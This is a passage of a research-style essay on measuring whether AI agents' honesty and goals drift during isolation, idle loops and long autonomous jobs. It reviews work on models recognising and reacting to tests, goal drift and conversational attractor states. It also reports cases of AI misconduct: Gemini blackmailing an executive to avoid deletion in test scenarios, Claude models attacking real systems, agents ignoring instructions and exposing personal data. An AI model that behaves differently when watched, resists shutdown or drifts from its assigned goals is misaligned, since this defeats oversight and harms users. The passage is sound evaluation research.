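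Researchers can study several features at once if they vary each one independently. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 in this way and collected 628,653 samples. They estimated the effects with the formula

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂)),

where b sets the starting rate for a given model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature. Adding c to the sum multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(c). A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so this method treats them as about equally large. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a model will also want the plain percentages, since the second rise means many more violations.

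### Hide the purpose

Expectation effects have a counterpart in models, since a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models.

Models can often recognise a test without being told. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records from tests and real use and asked which came from tests. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large developers did better than its predecessors. However, a model that can spot tests when asked may not check for them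 while it works.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* reviews experiments in which Anthropic suppressed its models' internal signs of test awareness. Misaligned behaviour rose from 8% to 17.5% in Claude Opus 4.6, but only from 2.5% to 3.2% in Opus 4.7 and from 1.6% to 2.2% in Mythos Preview. Suppressing these signs may affect a model in other ways, so the increases may not be due only to reduced awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers, though removing a remark doesn't necessarily remove the model's suspicion.

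*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, gave Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being tested as one reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. OpenAI also says that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

Models don't always behave better when they think they are being tested. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examined Gemini's reasoning in three sets of artificial scenarios, including one where it could blackmail an executive to avoid deletion. Gemini behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, but worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation. This is only a correlation, but it means we can't treat a bad result in an artificial test as either an upper or a lower limit on misconduct in real use.

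Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests will miss many cases in which the model suspects one. According to the review of Anthropic's results, internal readings suggested that Mythos Preview considered the possibility of a test without mentioning it in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signs of awareness in all six open models it examined, while *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models in its scenarios almost never mentioned a test. The second paper also found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. A test scenario with one failed batch among hundreds of ordinary ones should therefore work better than one with a dramatic email about a cover-up, even if the email has a convincing letterhead.

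After the runs, researchers can show the transcripts to fresh copies of the model and ask whether each one came from a test. If the copies label isolated runs as tests more often than control runs, any difference in honesty between the two could be an expectation effect. Suedfeld couldn't safely question his students about their suspicions, but questioning a separate copy can't affect a run that has already finished.

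### Measure again after conditions return to normal

At the end of the three weeks, the isolated agent keeps its context, a colleague starts writing again, and new batches fail. Researchers should watch whether it reports these failures when doing so has the same drawbacks as before. Asking whether it has been honest would have the same weakness as a questionnaire and might also reveal the purpose of the test.

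Researchers should make the same measurement on the control copies. If both groups are less honest than at baseline, the length of the job is a more likely cause than isolation. They should also follow every copy, not only those that lied, because copies chosen because they had a bad week will tend to improve by chance alone.

As another check, a copy of the model with no memory of the job should repeat the baseline result. If it doesn't, the test may have changed, or the provider may have updated the model without renaming it, which Kaplan says providers do.

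### Four explanations of a bad result

Suppose the isolated copies hide more failed batches than the controls. Their priorities may have changed, but they may also be mistaken about the situation, have lost an instruction or a skill, or be playing a role. Researchers can test these explanations more precisely than they could with people, because they can reload the context from just before a false report, change one thing and see what the agent does. The agent's output varies by chance, so they need to do this many times and include some reruns with nothing changed.

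| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken beliefs | Give clear evidence of the true facts before the agent reports | It now reports the failure |
| Lost instructions or skill | Repeat the full instructions; separately, set a similar report where honesty costs nothing | The reminder restores honest reports, or the agent leaves out failures even when admitting them is free |
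| A role being played | Rewrite the story but keep the facts, instructions and incentives the same | Its conduct changes with the story |
| Changed priorities | Vary the cost of honesty in several unrelated tasks, with the facts and instructions clear | It gives up honesty at a lower cost than the controls do |

The first three tests take fairly little effort, so it makes sense to start with them. More than one explanation may be true, and none of the tests is conclusive. For example, a reminder about honesty might make the agent suspect that someone is checking. Repeating all the instructions, not just the one about failed checks, makes that suspicion less likely.

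Mistaken beliefs have already contributed to real incidents. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models attacked real systems, and sometimes appeared to think that their targets were simulated.

When a model misbehaves because of a false belief, its values may still be at fault. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that if a model consistently misbehaves because it tends to form unreasonable beliefs, that is an alignment failure too. This seems right, especially if the beliefs are always convenient for the model. To test for this, researchers could give the records agent ambiguous evidence about whether an alarm is false, using one kind of check where dismissing the alarm saves work and another where it creates work. If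 the agent concludes that alarms are false only when this saves work, its priorities are probably influencing its beliefs.

Role-playing can be hard to tell apart from a change of priorities, because a model may barely mention, or not mention at all, that it sees the scenario as a puzzle or a simulation. One clue is whether its behaviour depends on consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether a forbidden action would achieve its purpose, and this usually made little difference to what the models did. They take this as some evidence that the models were responding more to the story than to the likely results, though the models may also have missed the often subtle cue.

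If an agent falsifies records because its context has come to read like a story about a corrupt clerk, the owner might need to change the context rather than retrain the model.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on how large the effect is compared with the normal variation between runs. Suedfeld's deprived students shifted 2.17 points more than his comparison group, and the standard deviation within groups was about 3.06. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a standardised effect, d, of about 0.71. The number of runs needed in each group is roughly

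n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This gives about 32 runs per group if d = 0.71 and about 390 if d = 0.2. We have no particular reason to expect isolation to affect a model as strongly as Suedfeld's dark room affected students, so 32 runs could easily be too few.

When each result is a yes or no, researchers use percentages to calculate how many runs they need. For example, if the agent admits a particular failure in 90% of control runs, they need about 200 runs in each group to detect a fall to 80%.

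These figures count runs, not individual reports. Thirty-two runs with 50 failed batches each don't provide 1,600 independent observations, because an agent's earlier reports stay in its context and influence later ones. The runs should also cover several jobs, or the result may apply only to customer records.

If a test finds no significant difference, researchers should say how large a difference it could have missed. Kaplan put 100 earlier exchanges into Qwen3.5-9B's context, written as if the model had given the answers. With reasoning on, the model's self-interest scores differed little or not at all depending on whether those answers were harmful or correct. Because the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 percentage points, the result is fair evidence that any effect on those scores was small.

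A test can be large enough to detect a shift in a model's average behavior but much too small to rule out rare, serious lapses. If 32 runs contain no serious lapse, the true rate could still be as high as 9% per run, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a lapse.

### When departures happen

A test that only counts lapses at the end of a job can't show whether the danger is on the first day or the twentieth. Time-to-departure analysis, which medical researchers use to study survival, records when each run first departs from the value. At every step, it divides the number of new departures by the number of runs still going without one. This fraction is the hazard, h. The share of runs expected to last through step t without a departure is

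S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ).

The method can also use runs that stop early for unrelated reasons. Suppose 5 of 100 runs depart on the first day and 15 others crash. If 4 of the remaining 80 depart on the second day, the hazard is 5% on both days and S is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. But this estimate assumes that the crashed runs were no more likely than the others to depart. If an operator had stopped those 15 because they were acting strangely, the estimate would be too high.

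*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied this analysis to 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps, using eight older models. At each step, an agent could wait or eat one marshmallow, which ended the run. An agent that waited until the end received two. The rules allowed eating, so this was a test of patience and consistency, not of honesty or any other moral value. Of the agents, 6.2% ate at the first step and 17.6% had eaten by the end.

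The simplest assumption about a longer job is a constant hazard, meaning that the agent's risk of departing from its values is the same at each step. If that risk is 0.1%, the chance of at least one departure within 1,000 steps is about 63%, the same as for 1,000 independent copies that each have a 0.1% chance of departing. But the real figure could be much higher or lower.

In the marshmallow runs, the hazard was 6.2% at the first step but averaged only about 0.7% after that. If it had stayed at 6.2%, about 72% of agents would have eaten by the end. The pattern also varied by model: Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had a low, nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 mostly failed early, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral had a second peak late in the run, which a short test would miss.

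The context can also change the hazard. Telling an agent that it was a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of eating at any given step by 8.65. Whether it could see other agents' choices made almost no difference, though hiding those choices is a very mild form of isolation.

Some runs may also be riskier than others. Suppose one run in ten has a 1% risk at every step because of something early in its context, and the others have no risk. The average risk at the first step is 0.1%, but only about 10% of runs will depart within 1,000 steps, compared with 63% if every run had a constant 0.1% risk. If instead every run's risk rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.5% as its context fills up, about 95% will depart. The average risk at the first step is the same in all three cases, so researchers can distinguish them only by letting some runs last as long as the real job.

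## Testing a model left without a task or a user

A model comes closest to sensory deprivation when it has no task or user and software keeps running it to produce more output. Its context then fills with its own text, much as a volunteer in a dark, silent room has memories and daydreams but almost nothing new to perceive. Apart from the opening instructions, the only outside influence is chance, because the software picks each word at random from those the model rates as likely.

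Researchers have tried this with single agents that read their own notes, and with two copies of one model that talk to each other.

### An agent alone with its notes

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models in a repeating cycle. In each cycle, an agent could reason, use a few tools and write a final message, which it received as a private note in the next cycle. It could also store and search memories that lasted across cycles, and write to a human operator, who answered but didn't usually start conversations. It had no other way to act on the world. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs in all.

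In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One copy of OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find food and designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a warning scent. It could not run code, so in the last cycle it traced its program by hand and found four bugs.

In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by writing to the operator, but it began by reading its notes about itself. It recorded the prediction as false, then argued that consulting itself first fit its nature.

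In the other seven runs, the agent turned to philosophy, mostly about itself. A Claude Opus 4.1 agent started with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank, and went on to theories of consciousness.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
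| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The choice of model clearly matters, but three runs can't show that a model always behaves the same way. A model that chose a project only 37% of the time would still choose one in all three runs about one time in 20. Szeider also kept output randomness very low, which probably made repeated runs more alike, although Grok 4 showed three different patterns even at zero randomness.

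The runs were also short. The model that wrote the most averaged about 83,000 characters of responses per run, or perhaps 20,000 tokens, while each agent in the Fermat project produced about two million tokens. A pattern that appears in ten cycles might weaken or strengthen over a thousand.

A bigger problem is that the instructions invited the behaviour Szeider found. They described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", told it to choose what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!" A records agent waiting three days for its next batch is in a different situation.

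The agents also differed in how often they wrote to the operator. Claude Sonnet 4 did so about eight times per run, and o3 less than once. When the operator questioned a link that the Opus agent had drawn to a theorem in logic, the agent conceded that it was prone to "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to scientific theories instead. This is only one case, but it suggests that a single remark can redirect an agent that has been talking to itself.

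No agent asked for more capabilities, tried to outlast its session or complained about its limits. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had little reason to do any of these things, because they had few tools and no goal that more capabilities would have served.

Szeider also switched the model after the tenth cycle. The new model received the old one's history and rated its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a mature human's). Grok 4 gave itself an average of 1.0 after its own histories but 9.3 after Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5 never averaged more than 3.7. So what some models say about themselves depends heavily on the text in their context, even if another model wrote it.

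### Two copies in conversation

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. When two copies of the model talked freely, they usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to spiritual language, symbols and silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

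The pattern appeared in more than 90% of these conversations, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), and *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) notes that the word "consciousness" came up in all of them. The pattern appeared even in conversations that began with hostility, according to Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments. It was much rarer when models had a specific task or role, but they still reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions, according to a passage of the card quoted by a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten.

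Newer Claude models behave differently. Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. Each conversation was 30 turns long and opened with some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common topic | Typical ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness and experience | Spiritual bliss (32% of conversations) |
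| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The real change may be smaller. Mythos Preview's uncertainty was mostly about its own experience, and it often opened by asking the other copy what its experience was like, so many of these conversations might have fallen under consciousness in a different set of categories. The change in style is clearer, with the average number of emoji per conversation falling from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

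Anthropic found no bliss endings in Claude models from the 4.5 generation onwards. However, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) found them in Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In five 60-message conversations per model, these four reached the final phases within the first half, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The two studies used different instructions and probably different definitions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted a phase in which messages shrink to symbols as part of the bliss state, whereas Anthropic may have counted the same messages as an exchange of emoji. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the pattern is limited to one company's models or has disappeared.

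It is also unclear what the newest models do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no section on such conversations, and neither do the later cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

Some of the Claude pairs invented a small task at first, but dropped it within a few turns. Szeider's project-minded agents continued their projects for ten cycles. Those agents were different models, with a lasting memory and different instructions, so we can't say which of these differences kept them working.

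### Why conversations settle

Any explanation has to account for different models settling in different places. Ko and Geiping had two copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and repeated this with different models. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar replies lie close together. Conversations by different models started in the same area and moved apart, while repeated runs of the same model ended in similar areas. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

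Their main measure of separation is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's own endings. If W stands for a model's spread and D for the distance between the two centres, the score for model A against model B is

S = (W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A.

S is above 1 for every model, as Ko and Geiping point out, but it could not be below 1 even if both models ended in exactly the same place. The repeated runs are better evidence. These copies also had a topic to discuss, so their endings may differ from those of copies with nothing to do.

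One explanation is that the loop amplifies a small bias. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to asking ChatGPT to reproduce a picture, then to reproduce the result, hundreds of times. The pictures ended up as caricatures of Black people regardless of who was in the original, perhaps because the model had a very slight tendency to make images more diverse. Similarly, Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, and in human writing, people with those traits may be slightly more inclined to talk about consciousness and bliss. This inclination would not show in an answer about flatworm genetics. But if spiritual language starts at one word in a thousand and increases by 10% with each message, it will make up about 30% of the text after 60 messages.

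If this theory is right, a model's leanings in single replies should predict where its conversations end, and the change should build up gradually. Claude Opus 4 fits the first prediction. Berg and colleagues asked seven models, with no lead-in, what direct experience there was in the current interaction. Opus 4 described some experience in all 50 trials, and the other six models never did. But the theory depends on tiny leanings, and this one is strong. Opinions also don't always grow more extreme. In Ko and Geiping's neutral discussions, each model's stance levelled off at its own characteristic point. A bias towards a topic or tone may build up more easily than a bias towards one side of an argument, but the theory doesn't explain why.

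A different explanation builds on an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist, which Ko and Geiping summarise, that post-training never fully defines the assistant character, so the model fills the gaps with whatever its training data associates with AI assistants. On this explanation, conversation with a person gives the assistant something definite to do, and without it the character falls back on the pattern that training reinforced most.

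The thin-character explanation predicts that a fuller character or a definite role should weaken the attractor, and that new post-training should move it. Both seem to have happened, since tasks and roles made the bliss state much rarer in Opus 4, and later Claude models settled into other endings. But the amplification theory can also explain these results, because a task brings in new subject matter that interrupts the build-up, and new training changes the initial bias. A better test would give both copies of the model a detailed character but no task. If the thin character is the cause, the conversations should settle less often, even if the model's leanings in single replies haven't changed.

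*The bliss attractor as entropy minimum*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the pattern to falling variety in the text. Entropy measures how hard it is to guess the next word. If eight words are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and if only one word is possible, it is zero. On this view, the conversation is heading for silence and passes through spiritual language because human inquiry tends to stop there. The essay predicts that entropy will fall steadily during a conversation.

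Endings made up of emoji, blank messages or silence fit this explanation well. Ko and Geiping also cite an experiment in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own text and ended up alternating between two versions. But none of the studies described here report measuring the predictability of the text during free conversation, although it is easy to measure directly. An ending in a single emoji shows that variety was low by then, but a bias or a thin character that took over much earlier could equally have caused it.

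Repeatedly building on its own output isn't enough to make every model talk about consciousness. Berg and colleagues told models to write a history of the Roman Empire and keep building on what they had written, then asked about their experience. Only Opus 4 reported any. When the instructions were to focus on the act of focusing, all seven models usually reported experience. Each trial contained only one long piece of writing, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after 60 messages. It does suggest that the subject an idle agent starts with will affect what it later writes about.

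### Repetitive input

There is much less evidence about models that receive the same input over and over. Anthropic tested this by repeatedly sending Claude Mythos Preview the word "hi". For about seven turns, the model remarked on the pattern. It then chose a way to fill the time, usually a serial story, which it made more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. One story had eleven animals on a quest to defeat "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi".

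The model often tried to get the user to say something else, which resembles the McGill students' requests for records they would normally have disliked. Its stories often dealt with loneliness or the wish to be heard. A model imitating a person in that position would likely behave this way, so the behavior doesn't show that the model lacked anything it needed. The model may also have taken a hundred messages of "hi" as a request for a game.

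Earlier models responded differently in informal single trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet threatened to stop answering and then stopped, while Claude Opus 4 gave a fact about each number as the count rose. The long build-up in Mythos Preview's stories is also evidence against a steady fall in variety, at least when a user is still sending messages.

This is weak evidence about how a model would handle monotonous work, because Anthropic's test had no task that the model could have done badly. A records agent that processes 10,000 almost identical entries can't fill the time with stories, and the main risk is that it stops checking the entries properly.

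### Did anyone measure values?

Most of these studies measured topics, style or what models said about themselves. Ko and Geiping tracked attitudes, specifically stances on policy questions. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) fed 1,000 long conversations to DeepSeek V3, asked it after each one what it was feeling, and sorted the answers into five clusters. Bricknell left the question of whether these clusters affect behaviour for later work.

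Lopez-Sola and colleagues came closest to measuring a value. They put each finished conversation into the model's context and then gave the model 300 requests for dangerous scientific information. Refusing such a request protects other people, so the results are some evidence about care for others. All five models with room to improve gave safe answers more often after the conversation, though GPT-4.1 nano barely changed. Most models still answered harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process, so they weren't just refusing everything. But Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless questions as before.

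The models also became more likely to agree that morality is relative. Their refusals improved, although someone who had seen only the questionnaire might have expected them to become less careful.

The improvement was larger after conversations that ended in bliss, but most of those conversations came from different models than the rest. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, harmful requests also succeeded less often after a conversation about arithmetic. A long, calm exchange may therefore be enough to produce the improvement, whatever its subject. A model gives up very little by refusing a stranger's dangerous request, so the test can't show whether it would tell the truth or protect someone when doing so made its own job harder.

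None of these studies tested whether idling changes a model's honesty or its care for others, and the theories about attractors suggest different answers. If the loop amplifies small biases, a slight tendency to exaggerate could become a habit. If a thin character causes the attractors, honesty might hold as long as training defined that part of the character well. Falling variety could make an agent's notes repetitive without making them less true.

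An experiment could start many copies of one agent with the same neutral instruction, such as "No task is scheduled yet", and randomly assign them to four groups. In each cycle, they would receive one of the following, in about the same amount:

- their own last output and nothing else
- their own last output, shortened, and a new encyclopedia article
- the same page of a manual, in place of their own output
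- a new encyclopedia article, in place of their own output

After 10, 100 and 1,000 cycles, researchers would duplicate each agent's context and give the duplicate a short job, while the original continued undisturbed. During the job, a batch of records fails a check, and reporting the failure means the duplicate must redo the work. The duplicate also notices that a customer's medicine is going to an old address, and warning the customer will make it miss a deadline. Researchers would measure how often the duplicates report the failure and how often they warn the customer.

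If both groups that read their own output become less honest, self-feeding is the likely cause. If both groups that get no new articles become less honest, monotony is more likely. A similar decline in all four groups would suggest that the cause is the length of the run or the lack of a task. Comparing settled and unsettled runs of the same model would avoid the mixture of models that made the bliss results hard to interpret. Researchers could also put one model's settled text into another model's context, as Szeider did, to see whether the text alone can change behavior.

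Giving an agent a job ends its idleness, so this experiment mainly measures the effects that remain after idling. Researchers can measure honesty during the idle period by comparing an agent's notes with the record of what it did. Szeider's software logged every tool use, and an agent that can't run code has many chances to write that it tested a program when it only imagined doing so. Counting such false claims cycle by cycle would take little work, and researchers could begin with the logs of the 18 existing runs.

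## Testing a model over long autonomous work

An agent with a job receives far more new material, such as files, error messages and the results of its commands, than an idle one. But its instructions usually come at the start, so the longer it works, the more text separates them from its next decision. Much of that text is a record of the agent's own actions.

### How conduct can change while the parameters stay fixed

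When a language model chooses its next word, it gives each earlier piece of text, or token, a weight called attention, and the weights add up to 1. If an agent attended equally to everything in its context, 500 tokens of instructions would get a quarter of its attention in a 2,000-token context but only 0.5% in a 100,000-token one. Real models attend unevenly and can learn to give instructions extra weight. Even so, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that attention to earlier text fades as a model writes more, and that models follow their opening instructions less closely within a few rounds of conversation. Boosting a model's attention to its instructions made it follow them better, but it also started to repeat them.

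*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents gradually stop obeying prohibitions but keep following instructions to do something. Suppose the records agent has to put a batch number in every report and keep customers' names out. Each finished report contains a batch number, so the agent has a recent example to follow. A missing name provides no such example, so the agent has to override its usual way of writing every time, guided only by an instruction far back in the context. If this explanation is right, the agent might stop following "don't leave out failed checks" sooner than "list the failed checks", although both mean the same thing.

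An agent may also remember an instruction but no longer act on it, and asking it to repeat its instructions would not detect this. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes remembering an instruction from acting on it in long conversations.

Long runs can also make an agent less competent, which is easy to mistake for a change in its values. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. At that rate, an agent that completes 90% of two-step tasks would complete about 61% of 32-step tasks. Padding the context with extra text did not make this decline significantly steeper, but compressing the context did. An agent with compressed context that also started at 90% would complete about 36% of 32-step tasks. So an agent that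 leaves a failed batch out of its report after a compression may simply have lost track of it.

### Drift from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, were the first to systematically measure goal drift. They put agents in charge of a fictional investment fund and gave them a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. At each step, representing three months, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell shares. Some shares served the assigned goal and others served a competing one, such as profit. The agent also received news articles and investor emails with arguments for the competing goal, but no direct instruction to switch to it.

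To score a run, the researchers compared it with a baseline run without pressure. If φ_b is the share of its budget that the agent spent on the right shares in the baseline, and φ_e is the share it spent on them in the test, then

drift = max(0, φ_b − φ_e).

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged this score over 20 pairs of runs. An agent that does better than its baseline scores zero instead of a negative number, so chance alone will push the average slightly above zero, and very small scores mean little.

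All four models drifted over 30 steps of pressure when their instructions only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agents to ignore every other objective reduced drift by much. The messages most effective at causing drift appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by explaining that higher profits would help pension funds. Outsiders could therefore use the agents' trained values to draw them away from their assigned goal.

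A harder test required the agent to pursue profit until the fund met a condition, then return to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the longest contexts passed 100,000 tokens. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Agents were generally worse at selling shares that no longer fit their goal than at buying ones that did. A records agent with the same weakness might write honest new reports but never correct its earlier false ones.

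Arike and colleagues then tested three explanations for the drift by changing the context. When they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, drift fell sharply in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions explained little of it.

Next, the researchers restored the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had done with random text. Drift rose with the amount of random text, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past replies. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original results were not significant. The test may also have measured a breakdown rather than a change of goal, because an agent that copies random text can't trade at all and gets the maximum drift score.

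Finally, they swapped the models' histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Sonnet's work than from its own, and Sonnet bought some wrong shares when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of the differences were not significant, but they suggested a problem that later research examined more closely.

### Drift that one agent inherits from another

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to its goal of maximising profit. The researchers then had each newer model continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, for ten steps.

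Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also drifted this time, usually further than GPT-4o-mini had. Models that reason before acting did better, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the investment tests.

This matters for any job in which one agent takes over from another, especially if a cheap model does the routine work and a better one finishes the job. The better model's clean record would be a poor guide if the cheap model had already spent a week marking doubtful batches as passed.

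However, this result is less general than it may seem, because all the newer models in the pressure test continued from the same GPT-4o-mini run, which may have been unusually hard to recover from. They also inherited its shares. In the longest goal-switching test, most of them spent new money correctly but didn't sell the old shares, and some may not have realised they were supposed to. When told explicitly that the goal applied to existing shares, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistently good behaviour, but most other models improved little or not at all.

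An agent's own history can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then edited its original instructions to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Sonnet with reasoning.

A simpler test of obedience did not predict which models would drift. When a user's message contradicted the original instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the original instructions more often than most models, yet it was among the most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Following instructions when a user openly contradicts them is therefore weak evidence that a model will still follow them after a long, misleading history.

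### When drifting is the better outcome

Menon and colleagues also had the models manage the queue in a simulated emergency room. The assigned goal was to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths and messages from the administration pushed the agent to put the sickest patients first. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned goal, and inherited drift was weaker than in the investment test, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler. But a perfect score meant prioritizing patients by insurance, so it isn't evidence of care for others.

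Goal drift experiments measure how closely an agent sticks to an assigned goal, which an operator can replace by editing a sentence. A value is broader and may require the agent to question its assigned goal. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test goals that models acquire in training.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on conflicts between their trained values and their instructions. Each agent was given 12 programming tasks in random order and an instruction that favoured one side of a conflict, such as speed over security, while comments in the code argued for the other side. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed an instruction to skip a security check for speed, but by the ninth task it included the check in all ten runs. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it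 drifted very little from the instruction. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke an instruction to pass on raw personal data once the comments argued for privacy.

GPT-5 mini would seem to get worse over the run if a researcher counted only broken instructions, but better if the researcher measured whether it protected users. Neither measure is quite enough, because an operator may have a good reason for an unusual instruction, and anyone who can add comments to the code could invent a security concern to stop legitimate work. A model can also act against a value such as privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 exposed personal data despite an instruction to anonymise it, and told the user that it had done so.

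It is hard to tell how much the length of the run mattered in these experiments, because each new task usually brought another comment, so the number of arguments grew with the number of steps. Some agents also broke instructions more often over time when there were no comments. But a second AI judge found no sign that they had planned these violations, so Saebo and colleagues suspect the agents simply failed to follow the instruction.

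*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) comes closer to measuring values over time. It had language models play characters who talked to one another, each with a value profile from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. By a strict measure, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters changed their values after their first two conversations, compared with 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B's. The characters still ended up some distance from their assigned profiles, closer to values concerned with physical and economic security. Since so few changed later, most of that gap was probably there from the start. However, a model could play a changing character without changing how it behaves as an assistant.

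### When one aim crowds out another

Most jobs require balancing several aims. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could do this in very simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps per task for each model. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly varying quantity near a target, and both models mostly succeeded. They did much worse when they had to control two quantities at once. In one run, GPT-4o mini controlled both well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 units above its target. In another, it added ever larger amounts and finished almost 11,000 units above the target.

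In a different task, the models had to build up two totals evenly. Each total brought smaller rewards as it grew, and there was a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku made a sensible adjustment but continued it after it was no longer needed. The first total started lower, so the model gradually raised its share of the ten units available at each step from five to eight. By then the totals were almost equal, and the model should have gone back to an even split. Instead, it gave the first total nine units, and soon all ten, until the end of the run.

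Pursuit of a higher score can't explain this. The last ten units added about 0.9 points to the first total but would have added about 6.3 to the second. By then the model was losing 460 points per step because of the imbalance. The model received these figures separately after every step, and its context window was far from full.

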